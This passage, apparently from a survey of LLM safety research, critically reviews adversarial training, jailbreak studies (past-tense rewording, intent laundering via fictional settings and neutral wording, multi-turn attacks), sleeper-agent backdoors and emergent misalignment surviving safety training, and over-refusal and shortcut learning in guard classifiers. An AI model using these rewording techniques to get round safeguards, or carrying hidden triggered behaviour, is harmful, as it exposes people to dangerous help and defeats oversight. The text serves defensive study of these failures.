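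The second-to-last row is an ablation in which Hu and colleagues trained on the diffusion-generated prompts but left out the search for harmful changes to the prompts' embeddings. This model resisted diffusion prompts even better than DAT, with an ASR of 23%, but random edits broke it on 88% of the behaviours. CAT on the original requests had the opposite result, with an ASR of 0% against random edits and 88% against diffusion prompts. Both models had a best-of-all ASR of 88%. This is good evidence that weak search and poor coverage are separate problems and that fixing one can leave the other as bad as before.

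Raising the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also helped, lowering the ASR of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. The main table gives 32% for DAT with the same 16 prompts, so the two experiments must have differed in some way. One visible difference is that the models in the scaling experiment answered only about 40% of XSTest's safe prompts, and models that refuse more usually have a lower ASR.

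Hu and colleagues then trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts instead of the 16 most effective. The ASR was 61%, worse than after training on a single effective prompt. They conclude that the training prompts must come from the part of natural language most likely to produce harmful answers. A simpler explanation is that the model already refused the ineffective prompts, so it had little to learn from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because a prompt's naturalness and its effect on this particular model could both influence whether it passed the filter.

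DAT also made both models refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3 8B answered 165 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts before DAT and 116 after. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 187 to 116. CAT, LAT and MixAT similarly increased refusals of harmless requests, but circuit breakers appear not to. Hu and colleagues discount the circuit-breaker result because that method's training data included XSTest. Llama's score on a standard knowledge test barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.9%, so someone who checked only that test would have missed the over-refusal here too.

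### How far DAT's improvement carries over

DAT's training prompts and its hardest test prompts come from the same kind of generator. The harmful requests in the two sets come from different benchmarks, so the test does measure performance on new prompts. But DAT was trained on diffusion-generated prompts, while CAT, LAT, MixAT and circuit breakers were not. The drop to 32% therefore shows generalisation within a family of attacks, much as the short-suffix result does. It doesn't show that DAT would resist another family of natural-sounding prompts.

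The other four attacks allow a fairer comparison. Hu and colleagues don't report a best-of-all ASR without the diffusion prompts, but it must lie between the ASR of the strongest remaining attack in their table and the sum of all four. That is 8% to 18% for DAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, it is 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. Diffusion prompts therefore account for all of DAT's clear lead over MixAT.

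DAT looks better in comparison with CAT, which uses nearly the same training procedure on different prompts. DAT reduced PAIR's ASR from 13% to 8% on Llama and from 14% to zero on Qwen. Neither method trained on PAIR, so the improvement on Qwen is some evidence that more varied prompts help against a held-out family. That evidence is limited to one such attack and 100 behaviours per model, and GCG's ASR on Llama rose from 4% to 8%. Hu and colleagues introduce the problem with past-tense and translated requests but did not test either, which would have addressed their claim much more directly.

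Their theoretical bound has a similar limit, because it covers only the average risk. It holds because turning the distribution of generated prompts into the real one means moving a share of probability equal to the total variation distance between the two. Moving that share can change the average loss by at most the share times the full range of the loss.

Suppose the generator is perfect except that it never produces past-tense requests, which make up 1% of real harmful prompts. The total variation distance between generated and real prompts is then 0.01. Suppose also that the trained model resists everything except past-tense requests, which always work. If a successful attack counts as a loss of 1 and a failed one as 0, the average risk is zero on generated prompts and 1% on real prompts. That difference is within the two percentage points the bound allows, but an attacker who knows about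 the weakness will write every request in the past tense and succeed every time.

The bound doesn't quite describe the training that Hu and colleagues ran, even as a statement about averages. It assumes that harmful replies are drawn from the real distribution and prompts directly from the generator, but the experiments used replies for only 100 behaviours and kept the most effective 1.6% of the prompts. Selecting the strongest prompts may well produce a better defence, but the bound then doesn't apply to the prompts the model trained on.

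## Safety fine-tuning that holds only for prompts like its training prompts

Before any adversarial training, developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Either way, the training data contains only a few of the many ways to ask for the same thing. The model has to generalise from those few, and it may tie refusal to the wording of the requests or the setting in which they appear.

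### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for this problem. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set. Pretraining therefore covers some kinds of request that safety training does not, and the model understands these requests but has never learned to refuse them.

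Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read it during pretraining and would follow harmful instructions written in it. They infer that safety training contained few or no such inputs, which is plausible, although OpenAI has not published the data needed to check. Ciphers, synonyms and unusual output formats can also get a model to follow harmful instructions.

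They distinguish mismatched generalisation from "competing objectives", where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. For example, an attacker might impose style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. Adding more kinds of request to the safety data should help with mismatched generalisation, but it does less for competing objectives, because that conflict comes from what the training rewards.

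Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own safety testing and 317 more generated by GPT-4, which they did not look at until they had collected their data. They counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. Safety training had drawn on examples like those 32, so the models had already been trained on similar subject matter.

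Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says safety training is prone to overfitting to the patterns it contains, and proposes that a model that resists each disguise separately may fail when they are combined. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it, because a larger model learns more abilities in pretraining and safety training has to cover each of them.

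### Two rules that fit the same examples

A small example shows why training can't always tell a good rule from a bad one. Describe each request by two numbers. Let $h=1$ if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and let $a=1$ if its wording is alarming and 0 if not. The model refuses when

$$w_h h+w_a a>\tfrac12,$$

where training chooses the weights $w_h$ and $w_a$. Suppose that every harmful request in the training data sounds alarming and every harmless one sounds ordinary. Then $h=a$ throughout, the left side equals $(w_h+w_a)h$, and only the sum of the weights affects the result. A model with $w_h=1$ and $w_a=0$ responds to harm, and one with $w_h=0$ and $w_a=1$ responds to wording, but neither makes a mistake in training.

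| Request | In the training data | Rule based on harm | Rule based on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, ordinary | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, ordinary | No | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, alarming | No | Answers | Refuses |

Only requests from the bottom two rows can distinguish between the rules. XSTest covers the last row, but a full test must also include harmful requests in ordinary language.

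A model can also learn a mix of the two rules. With $w_h=0.4$ and $w_a=0.6$, it still gets every training example right. But a harmful request in ordinary words scores 0.4, just under the threshold, so the model answers it even though it gives harm some weight.

### Asking in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very mild rewording in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They took JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, most of which a model would refuse outright, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people did it in the past. They tried 20 different rewordings of each request and counted the request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. They repeated this with questions about the future. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs), as judged by GPT-4.

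| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase. A single past-tense question already succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. If every request had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, 20 attempts would have succeeded on nearly all of them, so the 88% success rate after 20 attempts also means that some requests failed repeatedly even when reworded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found lower success rates for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and suggest that such requests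 contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes.

The past-tense rewording also turned many of the original requests from commands into questions. The future-tense rewordings were questions too, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of tense from the effect of asking a question. For Claude-3.5 Sonnet, the past tense succeeded ten times as often as the future tense, so tense mattered a great deal. For R2D2, the two ASRs were almost the same. This fits the earlier finding that R2D2 had learned to refuse commands and answer polite questions, in which case any question might have worked.

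Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why past-tense requests work better. The fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more benign. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the fine-tuning data, but the o1 models, which reason before they answer, give some support to the second. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes noted that a past-tense request might be harmful, yet the model answered because the request was about history. In those cases the model detected the danger but gave it too little weight, much like the intermediate rule above.

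A question about the past may also get a less dangerous answer. Many of the o1 models' answers were generic or left out details that an attacker would need. Under a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, the past-tense ASR was 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude-3.5 Sonnet and 50% for both o1 models. The increase over direct requests is still large, but its size depends on how much working detail an answer must contain to count as a success.

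The same judge also scored a better-known attack, GCG suffixes optimised on another model. These broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47% of the requests, as often as the past tense did. On the newer GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded only 1% of the time and the past tense 65%. OpenAI had evidently made its models much more resistant to the published attack between the two releases, and someone who tested only with those suffixes would have thought GPT-4o far safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

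### Adding past-tense requests to the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 JailbreakBench requests, paired each with the same short refusal, and mixed them with ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. To vary the share of refusals, they kept the number of refusals fixed and changed the number of ordinary conversations from roughly 900 to about 19,300. They tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

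| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that the model had not trained on, so the model had learned more than a list of 50 topics. The repair also shows that the past tense is not inherently hard for the model. The original training had covered it little or not at all. With 50 test requests, an observed ASR of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

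The result is much weaker evidence about other rewordings. Every new refusal in the training data followed a past-tense question, so the model may have learned to treat the past tense itself as a cue for refusal. The rise in over-refusal suggests that the model was partly becoming more cautious in general. A better test would include harmless questions about history, such as how people used to preserve fish, and harmful questions reworded in a way that the new data did not contain. If the model refused the harmless questions and answered the harmful ones, the added training would have replaced one cue for refusal with another.

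The trade-off may improve with more data. The mildest patch gave an attack success rate of 24% and an over-refusal rate of 6%, both lower than the untouched Llama-3 8B's 27% and 19%. But developers need to find each blind spot before they can repair it this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. Switching languages seems a far bigger change than switching tense, so intuition doesn't reliably predict where the next blind spot will be.

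### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that HarmBench and AdvBench both overuse phrases that make criminal intent explicit. Someone who wants help with a fraud would be unlikely to call it fraud or mention escaping detection. AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful requests that later benchmarks have drawn on, is also very repetitive. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of its requests had no near-copy in the list, compared with nearly 94% for an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one request in a group of near-copies will probably refuse them all, so AdvBench contains far fewer than 520 separate tests.

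They then used GPT-5.1, guided by eight worked examples, to rewrite the requests. Each rewrite both replaced alarming words with neutral ones or descriptions and moved the scenario from the real world into a fictional setting, such as a game. Another run of GPT-5.1 judged the answers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer served the original harmful purpose and would be usable in reality with modest changes.

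The table gives average ASRs over ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. In the last column, GPT-5.1 wrote another version whenever a rewrite failed, up to a total of three on AdvBench, five on HarmBench and four on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT, the third list, was not used to design the method.

| Requests | Original wording | One rewrite | Repeated rewrites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench (207 after removing near-copies) | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
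| HarmBench (200) | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT (288) | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

None of the ten models was safe against this kind of rewriting, which greatly raised the attack success rate for every model. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and from zero to 81.2% for GPT-4o. The models' scores on the original lists did not reveal this weakness.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words, more than harmful intent, drive refusals. Their results don't establish this, because fiction has long worked as a jailbreak even when the alarming words stay in. Separating the effects would require four versions of each request: the original, one with only neutral words, one with only a fictional setting, and one with both. The conclusion would hold if neutral words alone raised the attack success rate to 80%, but if they raised it to only 20%, most of the effect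 would come from the fiction, and the experiment would mainly have confirmed that role-play works.

The judge is another weak point. GPT-5.1 rated the output of a process it had written, and it rated almost every unsafe answer as practical (98% to 100% on average). Golchin and Wetter compared it with three human experts on 100 answers. It agreed with the majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other only 82% and 77% of the time. These figures are weak evidence that it can spot exceptions, because when nearly all answers fall into one class, a judge that always chose that class would agree with people almost as often. The experts' disagreement about practicality suggests that it is often unclear whether advice about a game amounts to usable help. One difference works in the opposite direction, since only the rewritten requests had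 to pass the practicality test.

Golchin and Wetter also suspect that AI companies' private tests rely on the same cues, because models that passed those tests failed theirs. That is a reasonable guess, but the models could also have passed because the private tests left out fictional settings, even if their wording was quite different. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and evaluating models and so has an interest in claiming that existing datasets are poor.

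### One message or many

Refusal can depend on the setting as well as the wording. The human testers hired by Li and colleagues usually took several turns, but that study had no single-turn test for comparison. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) published paired single-turn and multi-turn results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They scored each model on 2,006 single prompts. Across all the models, they also scored 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

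| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

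Nova 2 Lite ranked well below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on single-turn safety, but it had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversation. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR by about half.

Extra turns alone cannot explain the gap between the columns, because all three Amazon models had a much lower ASR in the multi-turn test. An attacker with several turns can always send the best single message first and stop there. Extra turns therefore could not lower the ASR if both tests used the same requests and opening messages and counted a conversation as broken when any turn succeeded. The tests must differ in their attacks, requests or way of counting. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal, and the reason for the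 Amazon reversal remains unknown.

The single-turn results hint that wording matters. Conley and Chang grouped the prompts by the kind of manipulation, and mild paraphrase had the second-highest attack success rate (ASR), at 29.2%, behind a form of impersonation at 37.5%. In the multi-turn test, the average ASR ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. ASR varied far more between models than between methods. Within each of the five methods, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

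The Claude models' multi-turn ASRs, which ran from 11.2% to 16.2%, are too close to rank with confidence. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so an ASR of 11% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if the attacks were independent. But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and the margin would be about six points if the attacks within a conversation always succeeded or failed together.

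Conley and Chang chose prompts partly because those prompts had worked well before, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product may add. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Cisco says the findings inform one of these, Cisco AI Defense, and argues that companies need protection outside the model. Chang was more cautious about such protection, saying in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

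### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

In all these cases the harmful ability came from pretraining, and safety training failed to cover some way of eliciting it. Similarly, when a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, further training can remove it in the situations that training includes but leave it in others.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with deliberately planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a harmful aim. They then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard remedies. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could survive fine-tuning on good examples, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

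Suppose the planted behaviour is slightly too broad at first, so the model misbehaves on prompts with the trigger and also on some that only resemble them. Adversarial training finds some of these similar prompts and trains the model to behave well on them. The model can fit this training by dropping the behaviour altogether or by limiting it to the exact trigger. If the search never finds the exact trigger, both solutions have the same training loss, and both score perfectly on any test that doesn't include the trigger.

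Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, they knew what triggered it and could check whether training had removed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that standard training can miss a hidden behaviour, but it can't show how often models acquire such behaviour without anyone planting it.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from a few bad examples

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour that was partly planted and partly accidental. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. The researchers supplied the insecure code on purpose, but they did not train the model on the wider misbehaviour or on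 any trigger for it.

Developers have tried to prevent the problem by mixing good examples in with the bad ones, but this can make a model look safe on ordinary prompts while it remains unsafe on prompts that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers in various proportions, then asked them eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. When 90% of the training data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. The rates were 25.0% and 43.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling code. Cutting the share of insecure code to 20% reduced these higher rates only to 22.3% and 31.2%.

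The cue can also be a subject. In another experiment they trained models on recipes, in which dishes of one kind contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed three of the questions to mention the same subject as the poisonous dishes, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's score on a test of truthfulness was no lower than before training, so that test would not have detected the misalignment.

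Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the code-like format, still about ten times the rate without it. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), and they were concentrated in two of the questions. A developer would reasonably count this as a large improvement.

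The third remedy they tested is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to behave badly, or permission to do so, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. This suppressed misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but the instruction became a cue for it. GPT-4.1 models inoculated while learning to write insecure code also misbehaved under innocent system prompts, including instructions to be honest. The original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code did not, so those prompts alone can't explain the result.

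A further test shows that a cue can work even when its meaning is reversed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a dataset designed to make them adopt the identity of a notorious dictator, and inoculated them with an instruction about role-play. Without the instruction, most of the models almost never claimed to be him, but with it they nearly always did. Instructions to do the opposite often brought the identity back too, presumably because they shared words with the original. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculating instruction, only near-copies of it brought the identity back, so even someone who knows the training data would find it hard to predict what form the cue will take.

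These experiments used small datasets and training examples often written by another model. Companies more often use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. To get closer to this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own training answers. Its misbehaviour then disappeared under prompts that resembled the inoculating instruction. Under the exact instruction, the misbehaviour rate was about 12%, down from about 22% when another model had written the training answers. Including the reasoning behind the answers in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

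The evidence closest to normal development comes from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking. According to Dubiński and colleagues, that study found context-dependent misalignment in a model after RLHF, and found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning. Because the misbehaviour arose from the training process, the study is better evidence that developers could encounter this problem unintentionally than experiments with planted triggers are. But it is one company's study, and it doesn't show how common the problem is in released models.

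Nobody has a record of a cue that arises this way. Dubiński and colleagues could write revealing test questions because they knew which examples were bad and what those examples had in common. A developer whose training data includes a few bad examples by accident would first have to notice them, or guess which formats and subjects to test.

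## Guard classifiers that recognise datasets instead of harm

A guard classifier can pick up irrelevant cues from its training data, just as a fine-tuned model can. Developers usually train one on a mixture of public datasets, some full of attacks and others of ordinary requests. These datasets differ in many ways besides harmfulness. If the attacks are long role-play scripts and the harmless examples are office emails, a classifier that can tell a script from an email will get nearly every label right.

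Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns a cue that predicts the correct answer in its training data but not in general. A guard classifier can learn such a cue instead of harmfulness if the cue predicts the label about as well and is easier to learn.

### How much the source gives away

Suppose dataset $i$ supplies a share $q_i$ of all prompts, and a share $p_i$ of its prompts is malicious. A classifier that recognised only the dataset, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would have an accuracy of

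$$\sum_i q_i\,\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

If every dataset is entirely malicious or entirely benign, this comes to 100%.

In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign prompts include general questions and a large set of emails from the company Enron. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for most tests, which left 17 datasets: six entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. Applying the formula to the published sizes and malicious shares gives 89.9%, so a classifier could label about nine in ten prompts correctly without detecting harm.

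It is also easy to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's guard classifiers are linear probes. A probe multiplies each of an LLM's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt) by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably malicious. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, the probe used the 4,096 activations of the final layer at the end of the user's message.

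Researchers usually test such a probe with cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Although no prompt is in both the training and the test data, prompts from every dataset are in both, so a probe that has learned to recognise datasets will pass.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes this advantage. For each dataset $D_i$ in the collection $\mathcal{D}$, one trains a classifier $f$ on all the others and tests it on $D_i$:

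$$\mathrm{LODO}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big).$$

Fomin compared the two tests using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means it ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

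The AUC fell on every model tested. It went from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The four probes would have looked equally good from the cross-validation results alone.

Results for single datasets varied much more. Accuracy on one mixed dataset of injections was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On the Enron emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, but on another mixed dataset it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two tests used different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught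 none of them.

HarmBench and AdvBench are both lists of harmful requests, yet when each was left out of the training data in turn, the Llama probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench but 90.8% of AdvBench. The AdvBench figure is probably high partly because HarmBench was still in the training data. When Fomin left out both lists together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This is closer to a test on a held-out family. Leaving out related datasets together made almost no difference for jailbreaks and injections.

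Datasets with only one label explain only part of the gap. On five datasets with both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation. But some of the fall in AUC may be an artefact of pooling. LODO produces 17 classifiers, and the pooled AUC compares malicious prompts scored by one with benign prompts scored by another. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than the rest, some pairs are ranked in the wrong order even though each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Scores do seem to shift between classifiers, because the best cut-off between malicious and benign ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. However, pooling can't explain the AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, another set of injections, because a single classifier scored every prompt in it.

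### Coefficient retention

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which cues the probe had learned. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active on a typical token.

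Fomin then trained a probe on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $D_i$. The coefficient retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in a probe trained on datasets A, B and C. The weight is 1.9 without A, 2.1 without B and 0.06 without C. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the retention is 0.03 and the feature looked important only because of C.

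One real feature had a retention of 0.03 when a particular mixed dataset was left out. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simpler check would have accepted it as a good sign of an attack. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama it ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

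Retention shows whether a feature depends on one dataset, which is a narrower question than whether it tracks harm. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed, however well it works. A feature that responds to alarming words could keep its weight even if it doesn't track harm, because every attack dataset may be full of such words.

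### Why removing the shortcuts didn't help

Deleting these 14 features changed the average AUC over the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, although it should have raised the average if the features caused the poor results on new datasets. Results improved by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin concludes that other features carry much the same information and compensate for the removal, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

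Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The table shows how each changed the overall LODO result. All but the last were tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the training or the input | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
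| Weight each prompt by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to closing a gap of eight points or more. Fomin didn't search exhaustively for the best settings, so a better-tuned version of one of them might close more of the gap.

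The failure in the second row is the most informative. A prompt's activations can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and flattened the space along them. Detection improved by 21.4 points on a set of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Flattening 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that distinguished the datasets evidently also contained information the guard needed. The guard's weights also overlapped with those directions far more than chance would predict (9.2% of their length, against 0.4%).

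We should expect some overlap, because the source of a text can be relevant to whether it is dangerous. An instruction to forward someone's emails is normal in a user's message but suspicious in the output of a shopping tool. A classifier that could no longer distinguish user messages from tool output would lose real evidence of danger along with the shortcut.

### Trained on jailbreaks, tested on plain requests

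In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that count words, which need little computing power, could replace neural networks. They combined nine public sources into 43,523 distinct prompts and first divided these at random, so that all nine sources appeared in both training and testing. They then made a single split by source, training on four and testing on the other five. The table shows recall, the share of malicious prompts that a classifier flags.

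| Classifier | Sources mixed | New sources |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine, counting words | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM, counting words and characters | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Random forest, counting words and characters | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (neural network) | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B (neural network) | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Mamba-130M (neural network) | 95.6% | 97.5% |

All six were within about three points of each other on the mixed test. The new sources separated them by more than 90 points.

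The word-counting classifiers had apparently learned the words that jailbreaks use to disguise harmful requests, and they missed harmful requests that were plainly worded. The four training sources consist largely of jailbreaks, while four of the five test sources (AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench's list of behaviours) mostly contain plain requests. Majhi and colleagues instead attribute the failures to new attack strategies.

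The classifiers were also confident when they were wrong. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline in which a lightweight classifier passes uncertain cases to a neural network. The classifier labelled 72.2% of the new attacks benign with too much confidence to pass them on, so the network had no chance to correct those errors.

Mamba looks like an exception, but it probably isn't one. The test contained 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 benign ones. The main score in the study was F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious:

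$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have a precision of 0.97, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.985. Mamba's F1 was 0.981, and its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 benign prompts. Meta's PromptGuard flagged all 100 and had an F1 of 0.984. The five sources were probably not new to Mamba, since its training data included altered prompts from the mixed collection.

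Gemma-2-2B shows the effect of such an overlap. Its F1 on the five sources was 0.795 after training on the other four, and 0.997 after training on the random mixture. About 70% of the test prompts would have been in that mixture, so the higher score mostly measures how well the model handles examples it has already seen.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 harmful and harmless behaviours. It takes this as evidence that the detector had memorised its training data. But the detector is meant to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's behaviours are plain requests with nothing injected, so even a detector that recognised injections perfectly could score zero. Fomin likewise found that ProtectAI's detector caught none of the plain harmful requests but 73.6%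 of the jailbreaks and all of the password attacks. The zero on JailbreakBench shows that a buyer shouldn't rely on this detector to block harmful requests, but it is weak evidence of memorisation.

### Probes that respond to phrasing

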